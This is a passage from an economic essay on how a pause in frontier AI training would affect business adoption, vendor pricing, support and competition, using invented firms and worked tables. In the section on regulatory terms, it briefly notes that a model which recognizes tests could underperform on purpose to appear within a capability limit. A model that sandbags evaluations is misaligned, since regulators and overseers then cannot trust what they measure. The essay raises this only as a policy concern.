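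Better serving would also lower costs. *How much benefit does a pause pace cost us*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, lists several improvements that could continue under a halt, including caching and better use of data centres. Caching means storing the model's work on repeated text so that it can be reused. Suppose 6,000 of the 10,000 tokens that the insurer sends with each claim are the same policy rules every time, and reading them from the cache costs a tenth of the normal price. The cost of a claim would fall from 6 cents to just under 4 with no new model, but caching the same rules could not lower it further.

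The insurer would hardly notice the difference between the rows. Cheaper computing alone would save it about $10,000 in the first year, against nearly $28,000 if prices kept falling at the recent rate, and either saving is small next to its integration cost. The difference would matter more for the agent that costs $600,000 a year. If the agent did work worth $530,000, the insurer would not use it today. After a year of cheaper computing alone, the agent would cost about $390,000, leaving a gain of $140,000. At the recent rate of decline, it would cost $46,000, and the gain would be more than three times as large. A halt would therefore hurt projects that use a great many tokens most, but it would do much less damage if it still allowed cheaper models.

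Test scores probably overstate how fast the cost of finished work is falling. A commenter on Roodman and Bye's article pointed out that firms also pay for failed attempts, software that checks the output, and the person who approves it. Those costs fall more slowly, and a halt would affect them less.

### Whether a freeze protects the leading firms

Vendors would keep these savings as profit if they could. Critics suspect that the leading labs are calling for a slowdown partly for this reason. Johns Hopkins University economist Francesco Bianchi said it was convenient for a market leader to ask to freeze the status quo, according to The Executive Brief's *Anthropic's Jack Clark and Marina Favaro push a global AI pause*. The EconoTimes article adds that expensive safety standards and limits on chip exports could stop smaller competitors from catching up, especially Chinese ones such as DeepSeek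 and Alibaba.

Lagging companies have caught up before by training better models. Evans notes that Mark Zuckerberg's and Elon Musk's companies returned to the leaderboards within six months. A ban on large training runs would have stopped them, and the leaders could have charged more for longer.

A related view is that slowing down suits the leading labs' businesses even if they are sincere about safety. In September, *Pacing the frontier is more about business models than AI models* (Albergotti, 2026) suggested that spending billions on a race for the biggest and most capable models may not be the best sales pitch. Thompson believes that the labs' safety concerns are real, but argues that rapid improvement has also created several business problems that slower progress would ease. The invented vendor's accounts improve by 55 as soon as it can cut research, which shows how large the relief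 could be.

But every rival saves money in the same way, and may use the savings to cut prices. thomaaaskirk argues that frontier labs can charge high prices only while they have the best models. A competitor can train its own model on a better model's answers, a method called distillation, for a fraction of what the better model cost. If the leaders stop improving, distilled and open-weight models catch up and prices fall towards the cost of inference. thomaaaskirk compares the result to selling electricity or groceries, where profit margins of about 3% are common. Similarly, Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* reports that models that run on a home computer trailed the frontier by a year or less, which suggested that no company could keep its market for long with a fixed level of capability.

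Open-weight models have come closer to closed ones since then. Pultz's *Where AI Compute Goes When the Models Stop Getting Better* cites an Epoch AI estimate that the best open-weight models are about four months behind the best closed models. Some models also cost far less for the same score. In *Revenue per megawatt*, the venture investor Tomasz Tunguz reports that the Chinese model GLM-5.3-Flash equals Claude Opus 4.8 on a widely used index and costs 90 to 97% less.

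Frontier labs have so far survived this competition by releasing better models. Tabarrok (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly*, argues that open models are less of a threat than they look, because each new generation of frontier models is both better and cheaper at any given level of performance. The Brussels think tank Bruegel (2025) warned in March 2025 that falling token prices were making it harder for AI companies to make a profit. Anthropic nevertheless made an operating profit in the second quarter of 2026, which is some evidence that cheap rivals don't always destroy margins. But Anthropic kept releasing new models throughout, and a halt would take away the defence Tabarrok describes.

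The two sides disagree partly because they imagine different rules. If a halt banned only models better than today's best, a developer four months behind could legally train until it caught up, and buyers would soon have several nearly equal models to choose from. If it banned all large training runs, the leaders would keep their lead of about four months throughout the halt. Even then, many buyers wouldn't pay much extra for the leaders' models, since a model four months behind is good enough for much of the work.

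Governments could protect the leaders much more by restricting open weights. According to The Executive Brief, the economist Luis Garicano argues that frontier companies worry about open weights because they threaten profits, and that a scare could lead to a rule allowing only "trusted developers". Models that people have already downloaded would still circulate, so the main effect of such a rule would be to make it harder for open models to catch up. A government that froze open models four months behind the frontier and let a few approved labs reach it would come closest to creating the protected market that critics fear.

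Price competition is also the most likely way for a halt to reduce the help vendors give customers. Suppose a company that hosts open-weight models has the same inference costs as the invented vendor but spends only 10 on everything else. It can sell the same amount of usage for 50. If the vendor matched that price, it would have 10 left after inference, but its support and research cost 35. Even if the lower price doubled usage, the vendor would have only 20 left. It would have to charge for its engineers' time or send fewer of them.

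However, customers would pay half as much for the model. A firm running the $600,000 agent would save $300,000 a year and could hire its own consultants. The insurer would save only $15,000, which wouldn't pay for much replacement help. Firms that use few tokens and need a lot of help are most likely to lose from a price war.

Vendors would also have good reasons to compete on service. A model's harness is the software that gives it tools, files and instructions and decides what it does next. According to Thompson, Claude Opus 4.5 became much more useful to programmers mainly because Anthropic had changed its harness. Vendors can make such changes without training a more capable model. If their models were equally capable, a harness that handles claims well could be the main reason to choose one vendor over another, and a vendor could assign researchers it no longer needs for training to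 improve its harness.

The firms that build on models might gain the most. Evans compares AI to mobile data. Traffic has grown by several orders of magnitude in 20 years and mobile networks now earn about a trillion dollars a year, but their share prices have stayed flat because the companies selling phones and apps captured the value. He thinks AI is heading the same way unless something changes. A halt would push it further in that direction by stopping improvements in frontier models, which are one of the few things that could keep prices high. The claims-reader company would then be able to buy a cheap, standard model from several competing suppliers.

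### The dot-com crash, expert systems and ride-hailing

No government has halted the training of a widely used technology, so historical comparisons are only partial. Each of the three below illustrates one possible effect of a halt: investors leave, specialists leave, or prices rise.

The Nasdaq index, which included many internet companies, lost about 78% of its value between March 2000 and October 2002. US venture investment fell from roughly $100 billion in 2000 to roughly $20 billion in 2002, and services that had relied on this money closed, including the grocery company Webvan. But internet use kept growing. The Pew Research Center found that 52% of US adults used the internet in 2000 and 59% in 2002. Over the same two years, online retail sales grew from about $28 billion to about $45 billion, by the Census Bureau's estimates.

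So an investment crash doesn't have to stop people adopting a technology that already works for them. But the comparison makes a halt look better for adoption than it would be, because the internet kept improving during the crash. Home broadband spread from about 3% of US adults in 2000 to about 16% in early 2003. Telephone companies had also laid far more fibre than anyone needed. Evans points out that most of the cost of fibre is in digging the trench, so the surplus stayed useful and cheap for years. AI computing, by contrast, is in short supply, and serving more customers means buying more chips. Someone buying a book online in 2001 also didn't first have to spend a million dollars redesigning an office, as a company adopting AI might.

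Expert systems are closer to the insurer's case, because companies had to build them into their work. These programs applied rules collected from human specialists, for example to approve a loan or diagnose a faulty machine. Many large companies built them in the early and mid-1980s. Enthusiasm then collapsed, and the market for the specialized computers that many of them ran on collapsed in 1987. *Early Expert Systems* (T. Grandon Gill, 1995) reports a telephone survey of the first wave, which found that about a third of the systems were still thriving and most of the rest had fallen into disuse between 1987 and 1992.

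Gill's explanation is more worrying for adopters than the number. Most of the systems were abandoned because users hadn't accepted them, the developers had left, nobody had properly taken over maintenance, or the company's priorities had changed, rather than because of technical or economic failure. The insurer's claims reader could be abandoned for similar reasons during a halt. If vendors and consultants moved their best people elsewhere, the model would still work, but there might be nobody to update the prompts when the claim form changed. Senior managers could also lose interest once AI stopped making news.

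Gill didn't compare expert systems with ordinary software of the same age, much of which companies also abandon. The survey also can't separate the effect of falling funding from the usual troubles of a first attempt. Expert systems needed specialists to rewrite their rules by hand, whereas an insurer's own staff can often change a prompt. Far more people now know how to use AI than ever knew how to maintain an expert system, so a firm that lost its developers could replace them more easily.

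Ride-hailing shows what can happen when investors stop paying part of the price. For years, Uber and Lyft used investors' money to keep fares low and attract drivers. Between January 2018 and July 2021, the average US fare rose 92%, according to the research company Rakuten Intelligence. Uber still reported 5.2 billion trips worldwide in 2018, 6.4 billion in 2021 and 9.4 billion in 2023, when it made its first annual operating profit. Many customers were evidently willing to pay closer to the full cost of the service.

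These figures don't measure how many trips the higher fares prevented, because Uber's count includes food deliveries, which boomed during the pandemic, and covers many countries where fares rose less. A shortage of drivers also pushed up US fares in 2021, so the end of subsidies explains only part of the 92% increase.

AI prices are less likely to rise as much as Uber's fares did. Computing gets cheaper each year, unlike a driver's time, and AI customers have more alternatives. Most US passengers can choose between only two large ride-hailing companies, while an AI customer can turn to several frontier vendors or any company with enough chips to host an open-weight model. Flat-rate plans that lose money on heavy users are a closer match to Uber. After a halt, vendors could no longer justify those losses by pointing to the next model, and would probably raise prices or tighten limits. Customers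 whose work depends on these plans would then have to decide, as Uber's passengers did, whether they still wanted the service at its real cost.

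## Combining the effects for different adopters and different halts

Under a lasting halt, the insurer would have no better model to wait for, but it might lose some of the help that vendors give with integration. Suppose that help is worth $300,000, so integration costs $1.0 million with it and $1.3 million without it. The help is probably worth less, but a high figure avoids understating the case for slower adoption.

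The firms in the table differ only in what today's model earns them. As before, each plans four years ahead, would earn $0.8 million a year from a better model due in a year, and would pay $0.6 million to migrate. All amounts in the table are in millions of dollars.

| Yearly earnings from today's model | Gain without a halt | Gain from adopting under a lasting halt, with help | Gain from adopting under a lasting halt, without help |
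|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 1.8 (adopts now) | 1.8 | 1.5 |
| 0.5 | 1.4 (adopts in a year) | 1.0 | 0.7 |
| 0.3 | 1.4 (adopts in a year) | 0.2 | −0.1 (never adopts) |
| 0.2 | 1.4 (adopts in a year) | −0.2 (never adopts) | −0.5 (never adopts) |

At $0.5 million a year, the halt brings adoption forward by a year, with or without the vendor's help. Integration would have to cost more than $2.0 million to deter this firm. At $0.3 million, the firm adopts under a halt only if it gets help. At $0.2 million, it doesn't adopt under a halt even with help.

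### Counting the firms in each group

Whether a halt raises or lowers adoption overall depends on how many firms fit each row. As before, each firm that adopts early adds one year of use, and each firm that gives up loses three. Firms that would adopt now anyway and firms with no use for any model don't affect the result. The next table shows three ways to divide 100 firms that are waiting today. Without a halt, these firms would use AI for 300 firm-years in total.

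| Firms earning $0.325m to $0.6m | Firms earning $0.25m to $0.325m | Firms earning under $0.25m | Change in firm-years, with help | Change in firm-years, without help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 10 | 10 | +60 | +20 |
| 60 | 20 | 20 | +20 | −60 |
| 40 | 20 | 40 | −60 | −140 |

A lasting halt raises total use only if more than three-quarters of the waiting firms adopt today's models. None of the surveys discussed earlier asked firms how much they would earn from using today's models, so nobody knows which row is closest to the truth.

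The number of firms that a halt could affect is also uncertain. *AI adoption in 2026* (Benaich, 2026) compares several sources that define adoption differently. In a McKinsey survey, nearly nine in ten respondents said their organization regularly used AI, but 36% of them worked at organizations with revenue above $1 billion. In September, 55.9% of the US businesses in the payments company Ramp's sample paid for an AI product, which Ramp counts as adoption. The Census Bureau's figure was at or below 20% in the spring. If an estimate starts from McKinsey's figure, very few firms remain that could still adopt AI, while about four in five remain if it starts from the Census figure.

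Most firms could also spend more on AI after a halt without total spending rising. Kharazian (2026), in *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1*, reports from Ramp's payment data that 1% of businesses provide 80% of the revenue that OpenAI and Anthropic earn from businesses. The median firm in that 1% spends $10,200 per employee a month, compared with $16.32 at the median firm overall. If the other 99% all raised their spending by half after a halt, the top 1% could cancel that increase by cutting theirs by an eighth. Most of those heavy spenders are venture-backed companies in technology, finance and technical services, so a loss of investor funding could affect many of them at once.

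### Four kinds of adopter

A ten-person accountancy firm that subscribes to a ready-made assistant has almost nothing to integrate, and at the median spending in Ramp's data it would pay about $2,000 a year. It has no reason to wait for a better model, so a halt can't make it buy sooner. If vendors doubled the price, an employee whose time costs $40 an hour would have to save about 50 minutes a month to cover the new price. Some light users would cancel, but most firms like this would probably keep the assistant even though it had stopped improving.

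A bank with long approval processes is harder to predict. Suppose it has the insurer's costs and benefits, including $0.5 million a year from today's model, but needs a year to approve any model. Without a halt, it would gain $0.6 million by waiting for the better model, approving it in the second year and using it for two years. It would gain $0.5 million by starting today, whether it kept today's model or approved the better one later. The bank therefore waits, though the difference is only $0.1 million. Under a lasting halt, it starts at once and has a model running a year earlier, gaining $0.5 million with help or $0.2 million without it.

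The bank's result assumes that the provider keeps the model in service for three years after approval. If the provider retired it 15 months after the bank began, the bank would get three months of use for a year's work. A halt that let providers retire models freely might therefore not increase banks' incentive to adopt them.

A halt could put a start-up out of business if its product needs a better model. Suppose it is building an agent to settle complex claims without a human, and today's model makes too many mistakes for any insurer to buy the agent. Available engineers and cheap tokens wouldn't fix that. If the start-up has enough cash for 18 months and the model it needs is due in 12, it has six months to start selling. A one-year halt would delay the model to month 24, six months after the money runs out. The start-up would have to raise more money or sell something simpler, such as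 a tool that prepares complex claims for a human to settle.

The effect on a developer of a fine-tuned system depends on whether the halt allows fine-tuning. If it does and the base model stays in service, the developer gains more than most, because it no longer has to pay for expensive migrations. If fine-tuning is banned, nobody can build a new system of this kind, and existing ones go out of date. Suppose a claims reader finished just before the ban earns $0.5 million in its first year and $0.1 million less each following year, as claim forms change. It would earn $1.4 million over four years instead of $2.0 million. The developer's gain would fall from $1.0 million to $0.4 million, or to $0.1 million if it also had to do without the vendor's help.

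### How long, how wide and how sudden

A halt with an end date can increase adoption more than a lasting one. The table shows for how many of the next four years each firm would use AI, assuming the better model was a year away when the halt began and was delayed by the full length of the halt.

| Yearly earnings from today's model | No halt | Six-week halt | One-year halt | Lasting halt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
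| $0.5 million | 3 | 2.9 | 4 | 4 |
| $0.3 million | 3 | 2.9 | 2 or 4 | 4 with help, 0 without |
| $0.2 million | 3 | 2.9 | 2 | 0 |

A six-week halt only makes these firms wait six weeks longer. A one-year halt puts the better model two years away, which is long enough for the $0.5 million firm to stop waiting. The $0.3 million firm gains the same whether it waits or adopts now, since two years of earnings exactly cover the cost of migrating. The $0.2 million firm waits until the halt ends and then adopts, so it loses one year of use instead of three.

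With the middle mix of waiting firms (60, 20 and 20), a one-year halt adds between 20 and 60 firm-years if vendors keep helping. A lasting halt adds 20 at best and removes 60 at worst. But the one-year halt could lose its advantage if vendors stopped helping until it ended. Firms that expected the $300,000 of help to return would have another reason to wait, and only those earning more than $450,000 a year from today's model would adopt at once.

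**Scope** matters because a buyer can turn to developers that haven't stopped. A halt at one company would mainly affect firms whose systems are closely fitted to that company's models. A halt in one country would delay some buyers longer than others. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei's estimate that US companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. If only the US halted and Chinese developers kept up their pace, a Chinese equivalent of the better model would arrive in 18 to 24 months instead of 12. With that delay, the insurer would adopt today's model now, and the $0.2 million firm would adopt the Chinese model later.

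A bank that couldn't use Chinese models would be in the same position as under a lasting worldwide halt. Chinese developers might slow down if they now train their models partly on the answers of US models, which would make the two cases more alike. Only a worldwide halt would leave every buyer without a better model, but it would be the hardest to enforce, so buyers might doubt that it would hold.

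**Announcing a halt in advance** would give firms a reason to wait that a sudden halt wouldn't. Suppose a government says that training will stop in a year, just after the better model is due. Every firm in the example that is waiting today would still wait for the last model released before the halt, and would gain $1.4 million, as it would with no halt. The $0.2 million firm, which wouldn't adopt after a sudden halt, would adopt the last model too. So advance notice removes the early adoption that supporters of the first claim expect, but it also prevents most of the losses.

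Advance notice would also help vendors, who could avoid signing new contracts for training chips and would be less likely to cut customer support in a hurry. But it would create a safety risk, because developers would rush to finish their largest training runs before the deadline and might spend less time testing models that people would then rely on for years.

### What the pauses of 2026 can tell us

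The pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic were too short to get many buyers to stop waiting for newer models. A delay of a few weeks changes the insurer's decision only if it was already about to adopt. The pauses were also too limited in scope, because OpenAI continued some of its training. OpenAI's two-week summer pause ended before the company announced it, so no buyer could have responded during the pause.

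In early August, Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that OpenAI would slow development of Astra, the model at the centre of that episode, until it had the right safeguards. By October, businesses in Ramp's data were paying for Astra.

The September pause was even harder for buyers to follow. Condon (2026) reported it on 26 September in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*. Training resumed on 1 October, but OpenAI didn't say so until 23 October, according to Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). For about three weeks, customers could have thought that training was still paused. Buyers also had little reason to expect a wider halt, since President Trump had said that the US would not be "putting on brakes" (Condon, 2026).

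Anthropic's delay is too recent to have any results. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that Amodei announced it on 30 November.

Ramp has customer data for the months around OpenAI's pauses. The share of its businesses paying for AI rose by 0.66 percentage points in September and by about 1 point in October, to 56.8%. The faster growth in October is weak evidence that a halt speeds up adoption, because adoption in this series has risen steadily since late 2022, according to FRED Blog's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026). OpenAI's own share stayed flat at 40.6% in October, while Anthropic, which hadn't announced a delay, gained 1.1 points and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI gained 2.2. Spending on tokens, however, grew faster at OpenAI (2.1%) than at Anthropic (0.5%).

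Trends that began before the pauses complicate a longer comparison of the two companies. In August, Kitson reported in *OpenAI regains ground in the corporate AI market* (2026) that OpenAI was already recovering among US companies, based on data that may predate the pause. Spending by the heaviest AI spenders peaked in July, before OpenAI announced its pause, according to SaaStr's *The Top 1% of AI Spenders Stalled in Q3* (2026).

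Price data have the same problem. Roytburg (2026), in *The latest 'crack in the thesis' for the trillion-dollar AI boom*, reports that the effective price firms paid for tokens fell 41% between March and early September, but most of those months came before the first pause. Phillips (2026), in *The AI boom has a new complication*, found that public price indexes were still falling in October. Competition is a simpler explanation than the pauses. Kharazian (2026), in *AI spend is being pulled in two different directions*, reports that cheaper rival models help hold down business spending. A general halt might also push prices down, but we can't estimate by how much from prices that fell while several developers were releasing new models.

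### Terms that would protect adoption

The people who write the rules for a halt could prevent some of the losses, though each measure has a cost.

**Guaranteed support.** Providers could be required to keep running, for a fixed period, the models they were selling when the halt began. A three-year guarantee would give the slow-moving bank two years of use after approval, just enough to repay its integration cost. It would need four years to gain its $0.5 million. Providers would have to reserve servers for models that few people used. They would also need an exception that let them withdraw dangerous models, but a broad one would make the guarantee worth less to the bank. If a provider went bankrupt, a regulator could have another company host its models, but each extra copy of the weights would increase the risk of theft.

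A halt that still allowed developers to train existing models would protect the fine-tuned claims reader and let developers fix faults for everyone. But a developer could present an improvement as a repair. A regulator could test each model before and after a patch, but labs' own research suggests that models increasingly recognize tests, according to SmarterX. A model that recognized a test and performed below its ability could appear to be within a capability limit that it actually exceeded.

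**Cheaper models of equal ability** would mostly help firms whose agents use a great many tokens. But a model that costs a tenth as much can attempt a task ten times for the same money, and ten attempts sometimes succeed where one fails. Attackers would pay the same lower prices as insurers and other legitimate users. Developers could also use what they learned about efficiency to train a much stronger model when the halt ended.

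Safety rules could also raise prices. OpenAI estimates that monitoring its research models adds roughly 20% to the computing needed to run them. If a halt came with similar monitoring of customers' agents, and vendors raised prices 20%, the detailed claims agent would cost $120,000 more a year and the simple claims reader $6,000 more.

**Public help with integration.** Tewari argues that subsidizing access to models may not speed up productive use if firms lack the skills and systems to deploy them. Shared tests, templates and training could do more. Tewari also suggests standards that make it easier to switch models, but these would matter less under a lasting halt because firms would have fewer reasons to switch.

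Replacing the vendors' help with public money would be expensive. In the middle mix, a government that gave $300,000 to every adopter would pay $24 million to 80 firms, 60 of which would have adopted anyway. It would therefore spend $1.2 million for each of the 20 extra adopters. The firm that earns $0.3 million a year from its system would earn $1.2 million over four years, but integration would cost $1.3 million, so its adoption would be a net loss once the subsidy is counted. Shared tools are more promising because they lower the cost of integration. If a $2 million set of tests and connectors cut that cost by $100,000 at each of the 60 firms, it would save them $6 million.

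The safety objection to public help is that some firms would adopt AI before they could manage the risks. In a SmarterX survey with more than 2,100 responses, only 13% of organizations had all four of the following: an AI council, an AI roadmap, a generative AI policy and an AI ethics policy.

### Errors in making the estimate

Earlier adoption doesn't necessarily mean greater value. Under a lasting halt, the insurer starts earlier but ends up $0.4 million worse off, so anyone who judged the halt by the number of adopters would wrongly count this as a success.

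Avoided migrations belong in the estimate only for firms that would have migrated without a halt. The insurer wouldn't have, because it would have waited and started with the better model, gaining $1.4 million. With a halt, it gains $1.0 million from today's model, a figure that already assumes no migration. Adding the $0.6 million cost of a migration would count the same saving twice, and the resulting $1.6 million would wrongly make the halt look better for the insurer.

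Estimates can also easily miscount vendors' money. A vendor that stops lending engineers to customers might use the savings to cut its token prices. An estimate that includes the lost help but not the lower prices makes a halt look worse than it is, while one that assumes the vendor spends the same money on both engineers and price cuts makes it look better than it is.

Spending is a poor measure of use when prices are changing. Kharazian reports that businesses' AI spending rose 1.65% in October while the average price of a token fell 21% in a month. If both figures covered the same purchases, firms would have used about 29% more tokens.

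The number of years in the calculation can also change the result, and not always in the same direction. If the firms planned five years ahead instead of four, the insurer's loss from a lasting halt would grow from $0.4 million to $0.7 million, because it would miss another year of the better model. But the $0.2 million firm would break even on today's model with the vendor's help, and over six years it would gain $0.2 million, so longer plans would leave fewer firms that never adopt.
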